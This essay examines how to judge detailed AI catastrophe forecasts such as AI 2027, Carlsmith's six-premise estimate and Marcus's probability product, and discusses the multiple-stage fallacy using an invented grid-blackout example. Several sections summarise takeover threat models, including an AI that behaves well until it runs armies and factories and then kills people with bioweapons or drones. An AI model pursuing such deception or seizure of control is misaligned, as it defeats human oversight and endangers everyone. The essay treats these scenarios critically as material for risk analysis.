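The writer can reasonably fall back from the claim in the first row to the one in the second. If the power fails for six days instead of seven, or in 2033 instead of 2032, her reasoning about suppliers and backups has still held up, and it would be pedantic to call the scenario wrong.

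The writer has less excuse for falling back to the third row, "something like this". Suppose a storm brings down power lines on a grid that uses AI. She could say that something like her story had happened, even though nothing she wrote about software played any part in it. If she decides only afterwards which resemblances count, she can treat almost any grid failure as confirmation. Falling back to "something like this" therefore saves a scenario only if she says beforehand what has to match, because otherwise the scenario can't be tested.

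One prediction in Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" has been counted as both a success and an error. *AI 2027* lists sweeping American controls on chip exports among its successes, along with models that reason in written steps and training runs costing $100 million, all predicted more than a year before ChatGPT. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, lists the chip controls among the errors, because Kokotajlo had expected them in mid-2024 and they arrived in late 2022. Both descriptions are fair, since the controls did arrive but not when he predicted. AI also beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he had predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda that he expected did not happen.

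The 2021 scenario still did well for a five-year forecast, but it is only one scenario, and people might have forgotten it if it had done badly. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of people could have written one as accurate, but most of them were busy with other jobs. If so, its success is stronger evidence that people who follow a field closely can predict some of its future than that telling a story improves a forecast.

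He also hopes that more scenarios would rid readers of false certainty by showing them different ways the future could branch. Kuhn and Sniezek's experiment gives some reason to doubt this, since people who read two conflicting scenarios were as confident as those who read one. A contest for alternatives to *AI 2027* drew only about 15 entries, and he thought most of them were poor.

### Grading the first year

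On 12 February 2026, the AI Futures Project posted *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, in which Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions for 2025. They found that AI had progressed on quantitative measures at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted.

At that pace, a year of real progress equals about eight months of progress in the scenario. The superhuman coder appears in the scenario in March 2027, 23 months after publication, but would really take about 35 months and arrive in early 2028. The scenario speeds up, though, so a pace measured in the first year may not hold later.

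The forecasters chose the measures and gave the marks themselves, though the total counted against them. The total also combines very different measures, including uplift, which is how much AI tools speed up people's work. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project admitted that the scenario's uplift figure for early 2025 had been too high, because METR had not yet published a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. According to another reply, at Second Thoughts, uplift got a low mark mostly because the forecasters had changed their minds about its level. The same reply says that the 80% mark for money averaged AI companies' revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with their valuations.

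Some claims were not suited to grading. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that nobody can grade the claim that a model was aligned (had the goals its makers intended) until something goes wrong. Another doubted that scores on coding tasks are much evidence of ability in software engineering, which involves far more than single tasks. The claims about alignment and coding ability matter more to the scenario's ending than the claims about revenue do.

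The team's forecasts have also moved back and forth. The model they adopted at the end of 2025 pushed their forecasts for automated coding back by several years. In April 2026, Kokotajlo brought his median for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026) shortened their forecasts slightly and looked for alternatives to METR's time horizons, partly because it was unclear what horizon an automated coder would need.

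A much larger change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By "superhuman AI researcher" they mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than rely on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main reason was a new METR study of the AI company Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

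凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the figures behind this. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. Since October 2025, a combined test score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). Lifland and his team use the same figure and calculate that it puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

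Each input is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9 figure runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests give values between 1.1 and 2.9. With 1.1, the same calculation gives 1.08, or hardly any acceleration. METR thinks faster growth in training compute can't explain the change, but the public version of its study omits the evidence.

The estimate still surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November below 4%. If METR is right, the story from 2025 came closer on this measure than the model from August 2026. This doesn't overturn the February grade, which covered many measures during 2025. Others have drawn weaker conclusions from the METR study. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027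 at somewhat under 50%.

### From early steps to later ones

Even if every prediction for a scenario's first year came true, that alone would not make the rest of the scenario likely. An accurate early prediction supports a later one only if the predicted events are connected, usually by a shared cause.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is about to speed up its own development. She thinks test scores would probably rise if this were true, but might well rise even if it were not.

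| | If the theory is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Test scores rise as predicted | 90% | 50% |
| A superhuman coder arrives soon | 60% | 5% |

Before seeing any scores, she should give the coder a probability of 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 21.5%. If the scores then rise, the probability of the theory increases to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.35), or about 44%. If the scores matter only as evidence about the theory, her estimate for the coder should rise to about 29%. But if she had thought the scores 90% likely to rise whether or not the theory was true, their rise would be no evidence about the theory, and her estimate should stay at 21.5%.

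People can therefore agree about the early steps and still disagree about the later ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. Someone may expect test scores to rise quickly but still expect human-level AI to take a long time, because she doubts that the scores measure progress towards it. Similarly, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been right, but sees little sign of the upheaval that was supposed to follow.

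*AI 2027* predicts early test scores and, later, a superhuman coder. Both depend on causes such as growing computing power and better training methods, so if the predicted scores prove accurate, that is some evidence that a superhuman coder will follow. It is much weaker evidence that the AI systems will turn against people, and practically no evidence that they could kill everyone.

### Where the detail runs out

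In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Kaveh (2026) complains that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on computer science and then "two or three vague paragraphs" on the extinction. His main example is *AI 2027*. Wennerberg (2026) quotes the relevant passage in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* The AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, which quietly infect almost everyone and are then triggered by a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down survivors such as sailors on submarines.

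Kaveh is right about this passage. The dozen weapons and the submarines sound specific, but the passage doesn't explain how the infection could escape notice or how a spray could reach billions of people. For the theft of Agent-2, by contrast, the scenario gives the number of servers and the copying speed. A reader who has followed that arithmetic may then trust the biology too, even though the scenario gives her much less to check there.

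Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* offers the blunt explanation that most people in AI who predict doom know very little about the fields where they imagine it happening. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two writers with long experience of environmental predictions, calls for a careful look at "the actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes". The missing steps need reasons, which more biological jargon wouldn't supply.

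The spray may not be essential, though. In Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?*, Alexander describes three ways an AI could kill everyone. It could release a bioweapon, but if it did so too early, the power stations would stop and the AI would shut down too. It could invent self-copying machines the size of molecules. Or it could behave well until AI systems ran the factories, the armies and most of the economy, as in *AI 2027*. It could then kill people with drones, by changing the climate or with household robots instead of germs.

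If Alexander is right, the essential claim is that AI will gain control of a largely automated economy. Kaveh's more important objection is to that claim. He argues that hauling enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a worldwide attack without being caught. Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*, similarly told The Guardian that enormous inertia in the real world would delay change, according to a Romanian article, HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). Alexander allows that the build-up could take decades longer, which would save his general argument but not the scenario's date of 2030.

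### Diamondoid bacteria

Molecular machines like Alexander's have appeared in these debates before. In a widely read 2022 list of dangers, Yudkowsky suggested that an AI could build "diamondoid bacteria", tiny machines of diamond-like material that copy themselves using sunlight and air. The phrase sounds like an established term. Because diamondoid molecules and bacteria both exist, a reader who knows some chemistry might assume that scientists had already combined them.

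In 2023 titotal, who later criticized the *AI 2027* timeline model, looked for the research behind the phrase and found very little. The idea comes from proposals for assembling diamond-like structures atom by atom. Researchers had explored these mainly through theory and computer simulation, and were far from building a machine that could copy itself.

Thin research doesn't prove that such machines are impossible, but a reader who took the phrase as a sign of scientific support now has to judge the scenario without it. Alexander concedes that the technology may be thousands of years away for humans, or physically impossible, but he says living things are fairly strong proof that something of the kind can exist. Living things do prove that molecular machinery can copy itself, but not that it could do so in diamond or that an AI could design it without years of experiments.

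### An opponent whose moves nobody can predict

A standard reply to objections like these would make the missing detail unimportant. Yudkowsky and Soares compare people facing a superior AI to a beginner playing a chess champion. The beginner can expect to lose without knowing how. Alexander imagines someone who demands to know how the CIA could kill him and, when told "with a gun", says he will wear a bulletproof vest and considers himself safe. Alexander worries that any specific answer starts an argument about that particular method, when the real reason for concern is how much more powerful the other side is.

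He is right that defeating one example doesn't defeat the general claim. titotal's review rules out one route to extinction but doesn't affect the others. But the reply needs independent grounds for believing that the opponent would win. In chess, those grounds are the countless games in which much stronger players have beaten weaker ones. For the CIA, they are its agents, guns and money. Without such grounds, the reply could be used to defend any claim. When it amounts to saying that only a superintelligence could know what a superintelligence would do, the CNA commentary is fair to call it a catch-22.

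Kaveh rejects the comparison with chess because the physical world has obstacles that cleverness can't remove. Chess also has such limits, since its rules make it impossible for a champion with only her king left to checkmate a beginner. An AI that has just escaped onto the internet may be in a similar position, with plenty of skill but few resources.

Alexander's patient AI is in a much stronger position because people have given it control. If it already ran the armies and the power stations, asking which weapon it would choose would be like asking about the CIA's guns. The reply works well in that case, but it doesn't explain how the AI gained that control. Alexander admits that this raises many questions, such as whether there would be rival AI systems to bargain with and whether countries could refuse to automate their armies. We don't need to be superintelligent to work through those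 steps, since people would be the ones taking them.

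## How should a detailed AI scenario be judged?

After reading a long scenario, most people have a general impression of how convincing it was. That impression mixes the quality of the writing and the writer's apparent expertise with the reasons for expecting the events. A reader can separate them by working through the scenario in this order:

1. State the outcome in one sentence.
2. Mark which details are essential to it and which are incidental.
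3. Remove or replace the incidental details, and see whether the outcome still seems as likely.
4. Check what each citation supports.
5. Find the essential step with the least support.
6. List other routes to the outcome, and routes that avoid it.
7. Estimate how likely the outcome is.

The estimate comes last because an early number can act as an anchor. A reader who has already settled on 30% may judge every step by whether it fits that number.

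For example, a longer blackout story could combine the chip count, response time and month from the second version with the reasons from the third.

### Stating the outcome

Whether a detail is essential depends on the outcome, so the reader has to choose the outcome first. For the blackout, she might write, "The country has a blackout of at least a week before the end of 2032." An ice storm could also cause such a blackout. If she only wants to know about failures of AI, she has to say so in the sentence, and the probability will be lower.

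*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes that writers on AI catastrophe often treat as one: human extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose any real influence over the future. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody survives, although people live all over the world in very different conditions, while someone who predicts disempowerment has to explain instead why people could never take control back.

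The sentence should also include any "if" that the claim depends on. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the probability that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%. His calculation includes a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, perhaps because of a worldwide ban. But the book's claim is about what happens if somebody does build it, and Yudkowsky and Soares want such a ban. An alignment researcher objects in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that the chance of nobody building superintelligence is no argument against that claim.

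Some scenarios need more than one sentence. *AI 2027* contains both a superhuman coder and the end of humanity, and the evidence for the two differs so much that a reader should apply the procedure to each separately.

### Changing the details

To sort the details, the reader asks of each one whether the outcome would change if it were false. This test can fail when two details support the same step. In the story, operators hand over control because solar panels and car chargers make supply and demand swing too fast. Either might be reason enough on its own, so each looks incidental when tested separately. If both were false, the operators would have no reason to hand over control, so the reader should also test such details together.

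Then she changes the incidental details. She renames Corvane-4, reduces its chip count from 48,000 to 40,000 and moves the blackout from February to October. The reasoning is the same, so the outcome should seem just as likely. If it seems less likely, the original details had persuaded her without giving her a reason. Replacing details is a better test than removing them, because removing them also makes the story shorter, and people tend to prefer longer explanations.

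Readers can also check their judgement by changing an essential detail. If the backup controllers run different software, a week-long blackout should seem much less likely. A reader who still finds it just as likely was probably not following the reasoning.

She can't forget the original story, which weakens both tests. She could ask a friend who hasn't read it to judge the altered version. A grid engineer may also have good reason to react to an incidental number, since an absurd response time suggests that the writer doesn't know the subject. But that should lower her trust in the writer's claims about controllers much more than her trust in his claims about regulators.

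### Citations and the weakest step

The reader writes down what each cited work shows and compares that with the sentence citing it. If the operators' purchase plans list the same software for the main and backup systems, that supports the claim that the two systems will share software, but it does not show that one fault would stop both. In a scenario with hundreds of citations, the reader can check those for the essential steps and a sample of the rest.

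Accurate citations can mislead if the writer chose them selectively. Melling, in his guide for AI and Faith, warns that scenarios often open with a short history of rapid progress and leave out the long periods when AI research stalled. He also warns against assuming that researchers will solve whatever the plot requires, such as how to let an AI keep learning robustly after training. He would start by assuming that existing methods can't do this. That may be too pessimistic for a field that has solved many hard problems, but he is right that the writer should give a reason for expecting a solution by a particular date.

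Good support for one step of a scenario does not establish the next. Sienicki and Sienicki divide a typical path to extinction into stages: a dangerous process affects the real world, spreads widely and survives attempts to stop it, and people then fail to recover. They insist that every transition needs its own argument. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) similarly recommends breaking a scenario into parts and recording the evidence, reasoning and assumptions for each.

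A reader who doesn't know where to look for the weakest step can borrow three conditions from the scenario-writing program of Abdelwahed and colleagues. An event has to be possible in the situation where it occurs. An action has to serve the goals of whoever takes it, respond to what someone else did to them, or set up a later action that does one of these things. And events have to connect causally, for example because one changes something that another requires. Here is the blackout story under those conditions:

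| Step | Can it occur? | Does it serve the actor's goals? | Does it connect causally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators hand control to AI | Yes, if the AI is good enough | Yes, they can't react fast enough themselves | It makes them depend on whoever supplies the AI |
| The regulator approves only one supplier | Yes | The writer gives the regulator no reason | It leaves the operators without a second supplier |
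| Operators buy backups from the same supplier | Yes | Yes, they avoid waiting years for a second one | It lets a single fault stop both systems |
| A fault stops both systems | Yes | Nobody intends it | It forces engineers to restart the grid by hand |

The regulator stands out because it has an obvious interest in keeping the country from depending on one company, so the writer needs to explain why it allowed this. The writer might say, for example, that testing each product costs too much. The reader could then look at how regulators have handled similar choices.

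Applying the conditions well depends on understanding the actors. In one example from Abdelwahed and colleagues, an oil cartel imposes an embargo. If the analyst forgets to record that the cartel wants an embargo, the program rejects the whole story. The opposite mistake is easier to make with AI scenarios, where a reader may grant that an AI's action serves its goals without asking whether it would have those goals at all. Marcus questions this assumption, doubting that AI systems would develop drives of their own.

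Abdelwahed and colleagues also took most of these conditions from research on generating stories, where they serve to make characters believable, so a well-plotted thriller would meet them. When they ran the program on six countries with data for 1 January 2021, its scenarios put 5 of the 15 possible pairs at war, including all three that went to war over the next five years. They published after those wars began, so hindsight may have helped, and the program doesn't indicate which of the five were likely. The conditions can identify steps that need a better explanation, but a step that meets them could still be very improbable.

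### Other ways to get there, and ways out

Blocking one essential step rules out only that route to a blackout. The country could still lose power for a week because of an ice storm, a cyberattack or a shortage of spare transformers. The blackout in the story also might not happen if the regulator approves a second supplier, the operators practise restarting by hand, or engineers can cut off one region before the fault spreads.

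Other routes to disaster can be more likely than the one in the story. The 2.6% estimate from Bentham's Bulldog covers only AI that pursues its own goals. He gives 8% to disasters in which people misuse AI, so the 2.6% leaves out most of the risk he sees.

The reader should list routes towards the outcome and routes away from it with equal care, because breaking only one side into specific routes can make that side seem more likely. Neither list will be complete, so she should leave some probability for causes she hasn't thought of. The scenarios that Abdelwahed and colleagues' program generated for the Suez Canal, for example, included the blockage of March 2021 but missed the production stops of January 2024.

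### The blackout in numbers

Now she can estimate. Suppose she gives these probabilities, all of them invented:

- AI runs the grid by 2032: 0.5
- All the operators depend on one supplier, given that AI runs the grid: 0.6
- A week-long blackout happens, given both of these: 0.1

The route in the story then has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 0.03. She then considers all other routes, counting only futures in which AI and a single supplier don't both control the grid, so that she doesn't count any blackout twice. She thinks these routes together add about 0.01, which brings the probability of the outcome to about 0.04.

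It may be easier to picture 10,000 futures. AI runs the grid in 5,000 of them, and in 3,000 of those the operators share an AI supplier. A week-long blackout happens in 300 of these 3,000 futures and in 100 of the other 7,000. So she thinks depending on one AI supplier raises the risk of such a blackout from about 1.4% to 10%, which is the most useful thing she has got from the story.

If the writer sets the blackout in February and considers all twelve months equally likely, the probability of the literal story falls to 0.03 / 12, or 0.0025. That is 25 futures out of 10,000, compared with 400 for the outcome. Someone who shows that the story is very unlikely to come true as written has therefore shown almost nothing about whether the blackout will happen.

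She can also see how much the total depends on the weakest step. Suppose she decides that the regulator will probably approve a second supplier, and lowers that step's probability from 0.6 to 0.2. The route's probability falls by two-thirds, to 0.01. If the risk in all other futures stays at 1.4%, those futures contribute about 0.013, because they are now more likely overall. The total falls by about 43%, from 0.04 to about 0.023. If she had forgotten the other routes, she would have expected the total to fall by two-thirds.

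Single numbers make the estimate look more certain than it is, and AI and Faith's guide criticises scenario writers for giving one outcome where they should give a range. If she thinks the three probabilities could reasonably be as low as 0.3, 0.4 and 0.03, or as high as 0.7, 0.8 and 0.2, the probability of the whole route could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 11%. Most of that spread comes from her uncertainty about the chance of a week-long blackout once everyone shares a supplier, so she would learn more from an hour with a grid engineer than from an hour spent on forecasts of AI progress.

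### Marcus's eight lottery tickets

Marcus also multiplied probabilities, for *AI 2027*, and got a far smaller number. Marcus supposed that the scenario needs eight unlikely things to happen, such as reliable AI agents, new forms of neuralese and particular political choices. He gave each a 5% chance, which he considered generous, and assumed "for simplicity" that they were independent:

0.05⁸ ≈ 0.00000000004

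That is about 4 in 100 billion. He wrote that an asteroid was vastly more likely to hit him.

Most of this result comes from assuming that the events are independent. If eight events each have a 5% chance, the probability that all of them happen can be anywhere from zero to 5%, depending on how they are related. It would be 5% if a single cause, such as a sudden acceleration in AI research, would bring about all eight and nothing else would bring about any of them.

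The truth probably lies somewhere in between. Suppose the first step has a 5% chance, and each later step has an 80% chance given all the steps before it:

0.05 × 0.8⁷ ≈ 0.01

This gives about 1%, or 270 million times Marcus's figure. The 80% is as made up as his 5%, and it may be too high for something like a president's decision. But even with 50% for each later step, the result is about 1 in 2,600, or 10 million times his figure.

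His figure also applies only to the story as written, on schedule. Marcus himself says that a delay in one step would push the timeline back. A ten-year delay would make *AI 2027* wrong as a forecast but would hardly reassure a reader who fears its ending. He has a stronger case that the full scenario is improbable, which its authors accept.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky, who had warned readers about burdensome details, also named the opposite mistake, the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone commits it by dividing an outcome into many stages, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them to get a small number. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at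 most a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to at most about 1.6%.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's estimates implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, but betting markets put it at 75%. Arbital grants that a low estimate may have been reasonable in 2015. The more likely mistake was keeping each later stage at 50% even on the assumption that Trump had passed the earlier ones, because a candidate who passes four difficult stages is probably stronger than he had seemed.

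Imagining such a result in advance changes people's minds less than seeing it happen, and even seeing it may not be enough. Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose* describes the six stages as a wrong path that Silver's website had committed itself to. According to the article, Trump could be recognised as a serious contender by January 2016 at the latest, because he had lasted long enough for the party's rules to favour him.

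Another error is to treat a stage as necessary when there is a way around it. Silver's sixth stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won enough delegates to avoid one. People also dislike giving extreme probabilities. Suppose an event is 90% likely and someone divides it into 20 steps. To get the right answer, she has to give each step about 99.5%, given the steps before it. That sounds overconfident, so she may say 95%, and her total falls to 36%. A sceptic who wants a low answer can get one by adding more steps.

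Arbital warns that an argument that multiplies the probabilities of many steps may be especially persuasive to people who know about the conjunction fallacy. They have learned that every added claim makes a story less probable, so a long multiplication looks like careful thinking. By the conjunction rule, the full story can't be more probable than its outcome, but the rule doesn't give the probabilities of the steps or rule out other routes to that outcome.

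Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should estimate in this way. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), the blogger Jeff Kaufman disagreed. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them, an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps going well. For example, he thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world that had got that far would have very cheap computers. He had also considered other routes, such as reviving the body itself, which he put below 0.1%.

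Kaufman admits that he had to correct his first version, and that it is hard to fully imagine that several surprising things have already happened. But he points out that businesses regularly estimate in stages how many people who see an offer will end up buying, and do better than if they guessed the final figure directly. Those businesses soon find out how many people bought, though, while a forecaster of AI catastrophe gets no such feedback. Silver's forecast doesn't settle the matter either, because an event with a 2% chance sometimes happens.

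Multiplying the probabilities of a scenario's steps is sound, provided that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggests that Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain why people seem reluctant to multiply even when events are independent. They may be used to situations where passing one stage is a good sign for the next.

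*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that people can also make the opposite error by adding up alternatives. If ten independent routes to a disaster each have a 1% chance, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. Someone who thinks 1% is overconfident and gives each route 5% instead will get about 40%. The researcher who answered Bentham's Bulldog gives a similar example in which anyone who assigns humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each year of the next century will conclude that it has a 63% chance of dying out. So the estimate can rise or fall depending on whether someone divides up disaster or survival.

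### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind for AI is Joseph Carlsmith's, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. "Strategic AI" in the table refers to these systems. Each probability assumes that everything in the rows above it has happened.

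| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building strategic AI becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Strategic AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder to build than AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some of it seeks power in such ways and does over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
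| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for catastrophes in which AI seeks power but not all the premises are true, such as when someone builds the system out of curiosity rather than because of any strong incentive. When he used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Modest changes to the premises could produce that increase, since adding ten percentage points to each of the first five probabilities would bring the product to 12%.

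He tried to guard against the multiple-stage fallacy by rewriting the argument with only three premises. He gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak confirmation, because he was trying to keep his numbers consistent and, as he admits, had got used to thinking in six steps. He also replies that shortening an argument can hide how many things have to be true. An error in one method of estimating doesn't show that another method is better.

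In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares gave the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He thought even this was probably too low, partly because he might not have allowed enough for the multiple-stage fallacy.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 1.3 |
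| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 35% | 95% | 2.7 |
| The dangerous ones disempower humanity | 20% | 95% | 4.8 |
| All three | about 5% | 77% | about 17 |

The method shows where Carlsmith and Soares disagree, though not which of them is right. The date when strategic AI becomes possible accounts for little of the difference. They disagree most about whether dangerous systems, once in use, would take over. Carlsmith thinks people might notice and correct smaller failures, while Soares thinks a sufficiently intelligent system could design weapons that leave no time for correction. A more detailed forecast of computing power would not settle this disagreement.

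The same approach helps in judging Bentham's Bulldog's estimate of the risk from AI. He gives a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligence, 30% that ordinary training fails to make it safe, 30% that better methods also fail, 40% that nobody shuts the AI down after a near miss, and 80% that it can then defeat humanity. Multiplied together, these give a 2.6% chance of disaster. He says that he conditioned each number on the earlier failures, and that disaster would be far from certain even if those failures occurred. His critic replies that it is easier to say this than to do it. If both kinds of safety method had failed, that would suggest that AI is harder to control than he now believes, and perhaps that people would also miss the warning signs. Someone who accepts this might raise the 40% to 70%, which would bring the total to 4.5%.

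Carlsmith mentions two doubts that dividing a scenario into steps doesn't remove. First, his picture of the future seems to him "a very specific way things could go", and such pictures usually turn out wrong in ways their authors didn't consider. Second, most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. He tried to allow for both doubts in his numbers, but only roughly.

### Does a procedure improve judgement?

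Nobody seems to have tested these seven steps together on readers of AI scenarios, though there is some evidence for some of them. In the Linda experiments, people made fewer errors when they counted cases or discussed the problem with others, which supports the advice to think in 10,000 futures and ask a friend. But those experiments tested only whether people obeyed the conjunction rule, and a reader can obey it and still give the blackout a probability ten times too high.

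The evidence on considering alternatives is less encouraging. Planners use sets of scenarios partly to counter anchoring and tunnel vision, the tendency to look only at familiar futures. According to Abdelwahed and colleagues, the evidence that this works is mixed. Kuhn and Sniezek's conflicting scenarios did not make readers less confident.

Reading about an alternative may be too passive. If Koehler is right that people who imagine an event see things for a while as though it were true, a reader who has spent an hour on a scenario with a blackout should also imagine one without it, and work out for herself why the power stayed on. That is a reason to describe ways the outcome could be avoided instead of just admitting that some exist. But a vivid story about competent engineers might leave her more complacent than the evidence justifies.

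Researchers could test the procedure on scenarios whose outcomes will be known within a year or two. Half the readers would follow the seven steps, and the other half would spend the same amount of time thinking about the same scenarios in whatever way they liked. Everyone would then estimate the probability of each outcome. A common way to score an estimate is to square its distance from what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower scores are better. If a blackout never came, a reader who gave it a 20% chance would score 0.04, and one who gave it 60% would score 0.36. If the readers who followed the steps scored better over many outcomes, the procedure would have helped them, at least with near-term events. It might help less with a catastrophe decades away, because readers would have to rely on much longer chains of guesses.
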